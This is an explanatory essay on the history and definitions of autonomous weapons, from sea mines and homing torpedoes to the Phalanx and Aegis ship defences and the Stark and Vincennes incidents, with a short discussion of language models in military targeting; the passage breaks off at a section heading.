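# How autonomous weapons have entered military service, and what the record suggests about weapons run by language models

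## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what past cases can show

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can pick out a target and attack it without anyone approving that attack. Some guns on warships work this way against incoming missiles, as do some ground batteries against rockets and aircraft. A few flying weapons search an area for enemy radars and dive into any they find. Diplomats have discussed such weapons since 2013, mostly with future machines in mind, but armed forces have owned some of them for decades. Military programmes in 2026 are giving language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a part in commanding drones and choosing targets. These programmes have almost no history of their own, but the record of the older weapons can help assess them. How much that record can show depends partly on which weapons count as autonomous, and people who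 study the subject disagree about that.

### The American definitions

In 2012, the United States issued the first national policy on autonomy in weapons. Many other writers quote or adapt the definitions in the glossary of the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). An *autonomous weapon system*, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. To select a target is to identify it as the thing to attack, and to engage it is to attack it. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage but need not approve each attack.

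Suppose a frigate's radar shows an enemy destroyer 80 kilometres away, and the captain orders a missile fired at it. The missile flies to the destroyer's predicted position, switches on its own radar, finds a ship and steers into it. Nobody can call the missile back, and nobody on the frigate guides it during the last part of the flight. It is still a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the destroyer. The crew must aim and time the shot so that the destroyer is the only ship in the missile's field of view when its radar comes on.

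Now suppose the captain knows only that enemy warships are somewhere in a stretch of sea, and launches a missile that flies back and forth over it until its radar detects a ship matching a stored profile. The captain chose the area and the kind of target, but no person chose the particular ship that the missile hits, so the missile is an autonomous weapon.

Groups of targets are harder to classify. The Department of Defense accepts a particular flotilla as a specific target group, so a salvo at a flotilla that the crew has located stays semi-autonomous. A general class, such as every tank of one model, does not qualify. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a case in between, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the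 tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

Both missiles in the ship example could carry the same radar and the same software. In practice, they differ in how long they stay in the air and how much area they can search. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) illustrates this with two weapons that home on enemy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is airborne for about four and a half minutes and is useless unless its crew fires it at a radar they already know about. The Israeli Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to look for a radar that nobody has located. The Harpy is a *loitering munition*,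 a flying weapon that waits over an area, finds a target and destroys itself in hitting it.

Supervision can give an operator little control in practice. Scharre and Horowitz note that when a missile is seconds away, an operator may have no time to stop a mistaken shot and can only shut the system down before it fires again. A single weapon can also change category during one watch. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes how sailors use the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects American warships. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. The categories therefore describe both a weapon and how it is used, so a count based on hardware alone will include guns that spend most of their service under direct human control.

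### Moving by itself and attacking by itself

Manufacturers and journalists also call a vehicle autonomous when it only steers itself. Scharre and Horowitz argue that the word is meaningless unless one specifies which task the machine performs alone. A self-driving car, for example, finds its own way to an address that a passenger chose. A military example is the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. Horowitz explains that they are to fly largely on their own while a human pilot nearby oversees any use of force. Such an aircraft has a great deal of autonomy in flight but is a semi-autonomous weapon. An automatic gun bolted to a ship's deck cannot move itself around, but in automatic mode it selects its own targets.

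A weapon's autonomy doesn't depend on how sophisticated it is. A simple mine, which Scharre and Horowitz compare to a toaster, has almost no machinery for judgement, yet it goes off without anyone taking part. A missile with excellent image recognition is still semi-autonomous if it uses that recognition only to hit the ship an officer chose. The Department of Defense also counts a weapon with *terminal guidance* as semi-autonomous, so long as an operator picked the target. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone or missile through the last stretch to its target, often after the radio link has failed.

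A weapon can "select" a target without making anything like a human decision. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that these machines do not decide at all, but carry out targeting rules that people wrote beforehand. In his view, the people who chose those rules made the decision to kill.

### A disputed label

Autonomous weapons are already in service by the American definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, also considers them to be in use, and gives the anti-missile defences of warships as an example. The definition in its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* nearly matches the American one, and adds that, as a consequence, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

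In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz started from the premise that autonomous weapons, whatever they are, "generally do not exist today". They concluded that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. If a homing torpedo counted, they reasoned, autonomous weapons would be about three-quarters of a century old and the whole debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing".

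The argument is somewhat circular, because one of its premises is that the category is nearly empty. Yet their own definition covered the supervised defences that at least 30 countries had or were developing, which they treated as a notable exception, as well as the Harpy and a type of sea mine that releases a torpedo. By 2025 Horowitz, whose former office at the Pentagon had rewritten the directive, was simply presenting the Phalanx, deployed since 1980, as an existing autonomous weapon.

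Some governments want a much narrower category. In a 2018 position paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, China described autonomous weapons in a way that fits almost no weapon in service. The features it listed included having no human intervene at any point in the task and being impossible to stop once started.

A sea mine meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon because, once someone arms it, it can explode under a ship that nobody selected. The Department of Defense nevertheless exempts mines from the directive. Scharre and Horowitz give the usual reasons for leaving them out: a mine is simple enough to be predictable, and it stays in an area known to whoever laid it. These are fair reasons to give mines their own rules, but weaker reasons to ignore them as precedents, because a navy that lays a minefield gives up the choice of individual target just as it does when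 it launches a searching missile.

The definition being drafted in Geneva by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has come fairly close to the American definition. The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if an operator set the parameters of the target beforehand. Delegations argued at length over the word "identify". According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, several wanted only "select and engage", while a few insisted on including "identify". Each added verb can narrow the category, since a weapon that left identification to a person might then fall outside it. In a United Nations transcript of the group's discussion of its 2026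 text, the chair explains that a system which picks its own targets from a given class still counts. The ICRC (2026) urged states not to narrow the definition any further.

Even writers who accept the American definition apply it differently. Heller cites Russia's Lancet drone as an autonomous weapon, and describes it as circling a set area before engaging "a preselected target". If a person preselected the target, that attack is semi-autonomous under the American definition. Heller adds that it is unclear whether anyone has used the Lancet without human supervision.

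Autonomous weapons are well over a century old if the category includes mines, and a few decades old if it starts with automatic guns like the Phalanx. If it excludes everything that a person supervises, only a handful of types have ever entered service.

### Base rates, and what distorts them

The choice affects base rates as well as law. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases, and the *reference class* is the set of cases chosen as comparable. Suppose a family wants to know whether a builder will finish their new kitchen on time. Twenty neighbours have had kitchens fitted and eight of those jobs ran late, so the base rate is 40 per cent. But this family's house is old and the builder has to move the pipes. Only four of the twenty jobs were like that, and three of them ran late. This narrower class resembles the family's case more closely and gives a base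 rate of 75 per cent, but it is so small that one more job finished on time would lower the rate to 60 per cent.

Choosing a reference class for weapons presents the same difficulty. A class that runs from sea mines to drones has many members, but most have little in common with software that interprets spoken orders. Restricting the class to weapons that search for their own targets makes its members more similar to such software but leaves very few of them. No rule determines which class is correct, so a careful analyst works out the rate for more than one and checks whether the answer changes.

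A weapon's failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure and what the count is divided by. A gun that has caused one fatal accident in forty years has a very bad record if the unit is the type of weapon (one type, one fatal accident), but perhaps a very good one if the unit is the engagement. The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, including human error, confusing interfaces, jamming and decoys as well as broken hardware and bad code. Under this definition, an operator who misreads a screen and allows a wrong shot has contributed to a failure of the weapon system. This broad definition seems right for a historical comparison, because a count of malfunctions alone would miss the mistakes that people and machines make together.

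Cancelled projects leave fewer traces than fielded weapons, which biases the evidence towards success. Scharre and Horowitz name two American loitering munitions that never entered service: LOCAAS, designed to attack tanks, and Tacit Rainbow, designed to attack radars. Other projects may have ended without leaving any published record. If ten projects led to weapons in service and ten did not, but only two of the abandoned ones appeared in print, a historian working from published sources would find ten successes in twelve attempts, or 83 per cent, when the true figure was 50 per cent.

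Secrecy hides accidents in a similar way. If a missile brings down an allied aircraft, the victims' governments demand an inquiry, but a drone that veers off and destroys an empty truck on a test range may produce only a classified memo. The known accidents therefore tend to be deadly and public, and their number is best read as a minimum.

Outsiders often cannot establish which weapons exist. After the Pentagon revised its rules in 2023, DefenseScoop asked it over several months how it was carrying out the required reviews, but the Pentagon stayed quiet (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In July 2026 Tan wrote that there were no reports of the US military deploying fully autonomous weapons for attack, but that the Pentagon had not directly stated that it wasn't doing so. Weapons fielded in secret would make the published adoption rate too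 low, the opposite of the bias from cancelled projects, but nobody outside the programmes can say by how much.

### Two routes for language models

A language model is an AI model trained on text, and often on images, that answers questions or acts on instructions in ordinary language. It can be part of a weapon through a *decision-support system*, where it sifts intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for people to decide on, or through an *orchestrator*, software that turns a commander's spoken or written order into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles.

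The example of the frigate's captain still helps show where the line falls. If the captain orders drones to sink three patrol boats that a lookout has spotted at a harbour mouth, and the orchestrator works out which drone goes where, a person has selected a specific group of targets. If the order is to keep enemy boats out of a bay for the night, and the software works out which boats are hostile and sends drones at them, no person has selected any of the boats. Each drone may still only be flying to a target it has received, because the software directing the drones made the selection.

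For this reason, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, want the definition to name such software explicitly. *Defining Autonomy* proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the program that commands one. They addressed the proposal to the Pentagon, which had 90 days to update its directive under a presidential memorandum of June 2026.

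The existing wording may already be broad enough. Scharre and Horowitz noted in 2015 that a "weapon system" includes the sensors, the targeting process and the communications links as well as the munition, and that these parts may be spread across several vehicles. CSIS concedes that the American test depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Its complaint is that officials and buyers habitually look at the drone rather than the whole system.

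The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists decision-support systems as a military use of AI separate from autonomous weapons. In principle the distinction is clear, because a person makes the choice. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, a habit known as *automation bias*, and an officer who approves whatever the software ranks first has still formally selected the target. The Department of Defense requires its weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Tan observes, that phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the circumstances.

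## Mines and homing torpedoes

A contact mine is a case of explosive that a crew lays in a chosen place and that goes off when a ship strikes it. Navies have used mines since the middle of the nineteenth century. The German navy's first proper sea mine, the C 77 of 1877, was an anchored mine with 40 kilograms of explosive and five detonators in lead caps, according to Marineforum's *Mine warfare in the North Sea*. In detonators of this kind, any ship's hull, whether a ferry's or a battleship's, could bend the soft lead and break a glass tube inside, and the acid that ran out powered an electric fuse. Germany was still using the C 77 when the First World War began.

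In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) counts mines among the precedents for autonomous weapons and argues that people always control such weapons, because people design them and decide when and where to use them. But people lose control over where a moored mine is used if its anchor chain breaks and it drifts away.

### The drifting mines of Port Arthur

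Mines proved their worth to navies in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905. A 1907 newspaper held by the National Library of New Zealand reported that mines sank one Russian battleship and two Japanese ones. The two sides laid 3,000 to 5,000 mines around Port Arthur, the Russian naval base in northern China, according to a US Navy memorandum attached to the Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906).

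According to the memorandum, the mines got loose when their chains rusted or wore through as the sea moved them, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke near the top, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in smooth weather. If it broke near the bottom, the weight of the remaining chain held the mine underwater, out of sight. Harbour masters on the China coast received reports of 100 to 150 drifting mines and warned shipping, but the navy thought these were a small share of the total. Many others washed up in Japan.

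In September 1905, a squadron of American warships steamed past the Shantung Promontory. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course struck a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. The memorandum lists 19 ships that drifting mines destroyed between 1904 and 1906. Twelve belonged to neutral countries, and at least three sank in 1906, after the peace treaty. The list leaves out most small craft. China's delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1907 put the number of Chinese dead at 500 to 600, many of them on fishing boats, junks and sampans that had vanished with everyone aboard.

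The Spectator (1904) reported that Russia had already answered complaints during the war by saying that no rule on the subject existed. Russia added that any mines found on the high seas must have broken away from moorings in its own waters. The American Secretary of State saw little use in making governments pay for the damage, because nobody could tell whose mine had sunk a particular ship.

### The Hague rules of 1907

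The US Navy did not want a ban on mines, because the country had a long coast and mines defended harbours cheaply. But Truman Newberry, the acting Secretary of the Navy, wanted to prohibit all unanchored mines. He objected to a draft rule that would have allowed them if they became harmless after "a limited time", arguing that governments would disagree widely about what that meant. He was also certain that engineers could build anchored mines that became harmless if they broke loose.

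At The Hague, Britain proposed the same ban on unanchored mines, and wanted to confine all mines to the territorial waters of the countries at war, with an extension off naval ports. Italy's delegate replied that a weak ship fleeing a strong one might need to drop mines behind it, and suggested a time limit of one hour instead, which Britain accepted. Germany's Admiral Siegel objected to restricting where mines could be laid, since a navy under blockade might have to lay them near the blockading ships, perhaps 20 miles out.

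The *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, concluded in October 1907, sets no limits on where these weapons may be used. Its first article requires unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them, anchored mines as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target.

The remaining articles were much weaker. Article 2 forbade laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships, so a navy could avoid the ban by naming a second purpose. Governments had to announce the danger zones they no longer watched, but only when military needs allowed. Navies had to convert mines that did not meet the standard "as soon as possible". An earlier draft had set a one-year deadline for unanchored mines, but the final text set none. Under Article 7, the convention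 applied only if every country in the war was a party to it. Germany's chief delegate, Baron Marschall, promised that his country would use mines only in "imperative necessity", and The Spectator (1907) saw "a world of significance" in that reservation.

The convention came into force in January 1910. Governments had signed it less than four years after the first sinkings off Port Arthur, but about thirty years after the C 77 entered service. This timing suggests that the harm to neutrals prompted the rules, rather than the introduction of the weapon.

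### How the rules held in the First World War

Germany laid its first minefield on the day the war with Britain started. According to Goldrick's *Anti-access for Sea Control* (2018), the converted minelayer Königin Luise placed it outside territorial waters in the southern North Sea, and it sank the cruiser HMS Amphion the next day. Less than three weeks later, in a statement reprinted in *The Use of Submarine Mines*, the British Admiralty accused Germany of scattering mines on ordinary trade routes and said that the mines did not become harmless after a certain number of hours.

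That charge came from an enemy, and part of it is irrelevant because the one-hour limit covered only unanchored mines. A 1919 newspaper article, Papers Past's *The Floating Death*, went further and claimed that the Allies had followed the Hague rules strictly while Germany neglected them totally. Goldrick's history is less flattering to the British. Some British mines blew up almost as soon as they entered the water. Others, laid in the English Channel, dragged several miles within days, as their designers had fully expected. In the Heligoland Bight, off the German coast, so many mines broke their mooring wires and drifted that they revealed the minefields.

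German moorings failed as well. In October 1914, the battleship HMS Audacious sank in a field of about 200 mines that the German ship Berlin had laid north of Ireland. According to an account of minesweeping on StudyLight, 70 of those mines, more than a third, had drifted ashore by the end of the following April, and sweepers did not finish clearing the field until July. This does not prove that Germany breached the convention, which allowed mines to drift as long as they were harmless.

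The British wanted their mines to expire so that they could send their own ships back through the Heligoland Bight. They fitted mines with soluble plugs meant to dissolve after 38 days and let the mine sink. Goldrick reports that the plugs were unreliable, and that the navy feared it had lost at least one minelaying vessel to an old mine that was still live. I would give this more weight than the accusations, because the navy was trying to protect its own ships and still could not make its mines expire reliably.

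The largest minefield of the First World War, the Northern Barrage of 1918, had over 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway, most of them American. The mines went off early so often that one escort ship recorded an explosion every two minutes for six hours. The barrage sank an estimated six German submarines.

The convention may never have legally bound anyone during the war, because under Article 7 its rules applied only if every belligerent was a party. Russia had not signed it, and the Dutch government's register of parties, Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907), lists a signature for Bulgaria but no ratification. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, concluded that both world wars had amply shown that the 1907 controls were inadequate.

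The convention's wording also refers only to contact mines. Lawyers disagree about whether its rules cover influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise without any contact. An article in War on the Rocks argues that they do.

### Unrestricted submarine warfare

Submarine warfare is a useful precedent for autonomous weapons, even though crews chose which ships to sink. Governments put a clear limit on a new weapon and then dropped that limit under pressure. By long custom, a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it and bring its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its concealment, and even a lightly armed merchant ship could then sink it.

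Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in February 1915 and began sinking merchant ships there without warning. That May, a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania and killed nearly 1,200 people. American protests led Germany to restrict its submarines, and in May 1916 it promised to sink no more merchant ships without warning. It withdrew the promise in February 1917, when its leaders judged that submarines could starve Britain into making peace before American help could matter. The United States entered the war two months later.

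The naval powers wrote the old custom into a treaty in 1930 and restated it in a 1936 protocol, which Germany accepted. Germany relaxed its limits on submarine attacks step by step in the first months of the Second World War. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare, but it ordered the same practice against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg tribunal did not base Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence on breaches of the submarine rules, partly because the American navy had fought the same way in the Pacific.

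Much of the difference between this limit and the rule on drifting mines probably comes from how much military advantage a navy gives up by obeying each. A mine that becomes harmless when it breaks loose is just as useful to the navy that laid it, whereas a submarine that has to surface loses most of its value. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that a limit on a weapon is most likely to be obeyed when the user gives up little by obeying it.

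### Torpedoes that steered by sound

Until the Second World War, a torpedo ran on the course the crew had set. In 1943, American and German forces began using torpedoes that detected the sound of a ship's propellers and steered towards it. Aircraft dropped the American Mk 24, nicknamed FIDO, on submarines that had dived. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* explains how it worked. Four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, sat around the middle of the torpedo, on its left, right, top and bottom. The body blocked sound from the far side, so a submarine on the left sounded louder in the left hydrophone. A circuit subtracted one signal from the other and used the rudder to steer towards the louder side. A second circuit used the top and bottom hydrophones to steer up or down. Until the torpedo picked up a strong enough sound, it kept to a fixed depth.

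The homing could not distinguish a German submarine from a British ship, so the designers relied on depth. If the torpedo rose above about 40 feet (12 metres), the depth control took over from the homing. This kept it away from surface ships, but also from surfaced submarines. Allied aircraft also did not drop homing torpedoes when working with surface ships. Even so, one of the torpedoes chased HMS Biter, a British aircraft carrier. The Mk 27, which American submarines fired at escort ships, had a depth floor instead, so that it would not home on the submarine that had launched it.

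The Mk 24 went from first discussions to its first success in 17 months. The Naval Submarine League names the first victim as U-640, on 14 May 1943, while WW2DB gives U-456, which a Mk 24 crippled two days earlier. The developers still tested it extensively. Bell Telephone Laboratories, one of two competing teams, made 192 trial runs in water between April and October 1942, and the other team, at Harvard, made about as many. The Mk 24 went on to sink 37 submarines. American submarines fired 106 Mk 27 torpedoes and scored 33 hits (31 per cent).

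A homing torpedo dropped on a chosen submarine is semi-autonomous, but that label is imperfect because the torpedo may not attack that submarine. In the Biter incident, the aircrew may have selected a target, but the torpedo homed in on a different one.

Germany's T5 torpedo, which entered combat in September 1943, had two hydrophones that steered it toward the sound of propellers (McLachlan, *Did This U-boat Sink Herself With One of Her Own Torpedoes?*). The nearest propellers were often those of the submarine that had just fired it, so the T5 ran straight for about 400 metres before homing, and the German submarine command twice told captains to dive deep after firing. The crew of U-862 had to crash-dive to 200 feet and keep silent to escape their own torpedo.

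It is uncertain whether a T5 ever sank the submarine that fired it. U-972 disappeared, and McLachlan considers its own torpedo and an Allied ship equally possible causes. Divers who found the wreck of U-869 off New Jersey in 1991 also considered a circling torpedo, but a later American assessment credited two US destroyer escorts with the sinking. The clearest cases of submarines sunk by their own torpedoes are the American submarines Tullibee and Tang, both lost in 1944. Their torpedoes had no homing system and ran in a circle, and the facts are known because a few men survived. There are no witnesses when a submarine is lost with its whole crew, so the German total could be zero or several.

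Homing torpedoes got safety measures much sooner than mines did. Engineers built the depth limits into the Mk 24 before it entered service, though no treaty required them to. The torpedo's most likely accidental victims were the navy's own ships and crews, while drifting mines had mostly killed people who had no say in their design.

### Landmines and the Ottawa Convention

Armies laid millions of landmines in the Second World War and in many later conflicts. An anti-personnel mine goes off when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire, and can do so decades after the soldiers have left. In the mid-1990s, the ICRC estimated that mines were killing about 800 people a month and injuring another 1,200, many of them civilians.

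Governments first tried technical limits, much as they had at The Hague. A 1980 protocol restricted the use of landmines, and a 1996 amendment required anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas to destroy themselves. At least nine in ten had to do so within 30 days, and a backup mechanism had to ensure that no more than one in a thousand still worked after 120 days. The protocol is part of the United Nations convention under which diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons.

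Many governments and campaigners thought this far too weak, and negotiated a ban outside the United Nations talks. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, in force since March 1999, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It covers mines that explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control or those designed for vehicles. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. By 2013 recorded casualties had fallen below 4,000 a year, although a count of recorded cases is not strictly comparable with the earlier estimate.

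In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland, which has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia and had joined the convention only in 2012, announced the same intention in April. Russia was not bound by the ban and had used mines heavily in Ukraine. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, arguing that the stigma against these mines was worth preserving.

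The five countries left in peacetime, after giving the six months' notice that the convention requires. Ukraine could not leave this way, because a country at war when its notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation, which the text does not provide for.

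## Automatic ship defence: Phalanx and Aegis

Navies put automatic guns on their ships because missiles had become too fast for crews to stop. In October 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles and killed 47 of its crew. Later missiles, such as the French Exocet, flew a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the earth hid them from a ship's radar until they were close.

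### Seconds to react

How far away a radar can detect such a missile depends on the heights of both. A standard approximation, in kilometres, is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres. If the radar is 16 metres above the water and the missile is at 4 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in 82 seconds. In that time someone has to notice it among the echoes from the waves, decide it is a missile, get permission to shoot, and aim. If the waves hide it until it is 10 kilometres away, 33 seconds remain.

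A short-range gun has much less time. In the 1980s the American Phalanx had a range of about one mile and fired 3,000 rounds a minute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The same missile crosses that mile in just over five seconds, long enough for the gun to fire about 270 rounds. A supersonic missile at 700 metres a second crosses it in 2.3 seconds, which is too short for anyone to usefully check a target and approve a shot.

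A crew may also be too slow to handle a salvo. Suppose eight missiles come over the horizon together, and the crew needs 20 seconds to check each one and assign a weapon to it. In 82 seconds, the crew can deal with four. Software that needs one second for each can deal with all eight, as long as the ship has enough weapons ready. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that most weapons able to select and attack targets on their own were defensive. Armed forces supervised these weapons and intended them to fire by themselves only when people would be too slow.

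### How Phalanx works

Phalanx combines two radars, a computer and a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun on a single mount. The first radar searches the sky and sea around the ship, and the computer works out the distance, speed and direction of each object it finds. The computer then applies three tests:

- Is the object getting closer?
- Could it still manoeuvre to hit the ship?
- Is its speed between a stored minimum and maximum?

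If an object passes all three tests, the second radar locks on to it. The computer predicts where the object will be when the bullets arrive, and the gun fires once the object is in range. The radar follows both the target and the bullets, so the computer can measure how far the bullets miss and correct the aim. Firing stops when the object no longer passes the tests, and the search starts again.

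None of these tests identifies who owns the object. Phalanx does not check the radio signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, so the crew has to keep it from firing at those aircraft. It searches for and tracks targets in both automatic and manual modes, but in manual mode a person must order it to fire. The version on British ships can reportedly track six targets at once, according to Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

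The US Navy tried a Phalanx prototype at sea in 1973, and the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea received the first production guns in 1980. Britain hurriedly bought Phalanx in 1982, after Argentine Exocets had hit its ships in the Falklands War. More than twenty countries have since adopted it, and the Netherlands, the Soviet Union and China built similar guns.

### How Aegis works

Aegis covers a much larger area than Phalanx. It connects a warship's main radar, computers and missile launchers so the ship can track well over a hundred objects and fire at several of them at once. The US Navy tested it on a trials ship from 1974, and the first cruiser to carry it, USS Ticonderoga, entered service in 1983. Japan followed in 1993, and later Spain, Norway, South Korea and Australia.

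A captain can choose in advance how much Aegis does by itself. In the most cautious setting, people order each step of an attack. In the middle settings, computers rank threats, match missiles to them and prepare the launch, but a person must authorise it. In the most automatic setting, Aegis launches missiles at any object that meets stored criteria unless someone intervenes. Under the American definitions, Aegis is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in this last setting and a semi-autonomous weapon in the others.

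The stored criteria are rules that the navy calls doctrine. Near a coast with busy air routes, for example, a captain might allow automatic launches only against objects that fly below 100 metres, move faster than 250 metres a second and approach from the open sea. A cruising airliner might nearly meet the speed rule but would be thousands of metres too high. In an open-ocean war with no civilian aircraft nearby, the captain could loosen all three rules.

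### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The pilot had apparently mistaken it for an Iranian ship. Stark fired no shots, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

The crew had far more time to react than the short flight of a sea-skimming missile would suggest. According to the partly redacted inquiry report released by the U.S. Navy (2018), the captain knew about the jet by 8.15 p.m., almost an hour before the attack. At about 9.03 a radar operator asked to send the pilot a warning, and the officer in charge of the operations room replied, "No, wait". At 9.05 the jet turned towards the ship from 60 kilometres away, and nobody noticed for two minutes. The officers had assumed it would fly past.

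The blog Naval Gazing (2025) gives the launch distances as 22 and 15 nautical miles (41 and 28 kilometres). At 300 metres a second, the first missile would have taken about two and a quarter minutes to arrive, which fits the inquiry's times of 9.07 for the launch and 9.09 for the hit. A lookout saw the launch but at first thought the light was something on the surface of the sea.

Phalanx did not fire because the crew had left it in stand-by, a mode in which it does not look for targets. The inquiry found that the gun was in stand-by during the entire attack. Early press reports, which had less evidence than the inquiry, included a slightly different account from the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic mode it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not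 hostile. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode.

The gun had also been failing one of its tests intermittently because of a wrongly connected wire. The crew had not fired it since 22 March, and mistakenly believed they could practise firing it only in approved areas. Its operator had gone to the toilet at 8.50, and a colleague did not send anyone to find the operator until 9.04.

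Automatic mode might not have saved the ship either. Frigates of this class carry Phalanx near the stern, and the missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, so the ship's structure was in the way. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the crew never turned the ship to give the gun a clear shot. The attack is evidence that a supervised weapon depends on the people who maintain it, switch it on and steer the ship, but it is poor evidence about how well Phalanx works.

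The navy reprimanded Brindel and the weapons officer, and both left the service. It also revised the rules on when ships in the Gulf could shoot. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said captains learned from the change that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The old rules already included a statement that the United States did not intend to absorb a first attack, so the revision probably changed what captains thought their superiors expected more than what the rules allowed.

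### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian air force, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Seven minutes later, Vincennes shot it down and killed all 290 people on board.

Aegis recorded what its radar tracked and many of the buttons that operators pressed, so investigators could compare these recordings with what the crew remembered and reported. The two differed on almost every important point.

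| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing all the way, to 13,500 feet when the first missile hit | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | An ordinary code that the airport had assigned | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from its centre | Off the usual airliner route and moving into an attack position |

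The military code probably did appear on a display. An operator on Vincennes used a separate control unit to query aircraft transponders, radio devices that reply with a code. The unit covered a chosen distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. The investigators thought the operator might have left it set to the distance of Bandar Abbas and received a reply from a different aircraft there. The main Aegis computers never attached the military code to the airliner, but the operator announced a possible F-14 and the crew kept that identification.

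The altitude reports are harder to explain. One crew member kept reporting that the aircraft was descending while that crew member's own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people under stress reject information that does not fit what they expect. The crew had been warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and the investigators also listed the memory of Stark among the pressures on the crew.

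A mix-up over track numbers may have contributed. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed the number to 4131. Track number 4474 later belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, and one operator called up that number for five seconds. The crew wrongly gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, which is very close to 448, but the similarity does not prove that anyone read the wrong aircraft's data.

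#### Who decided to fire

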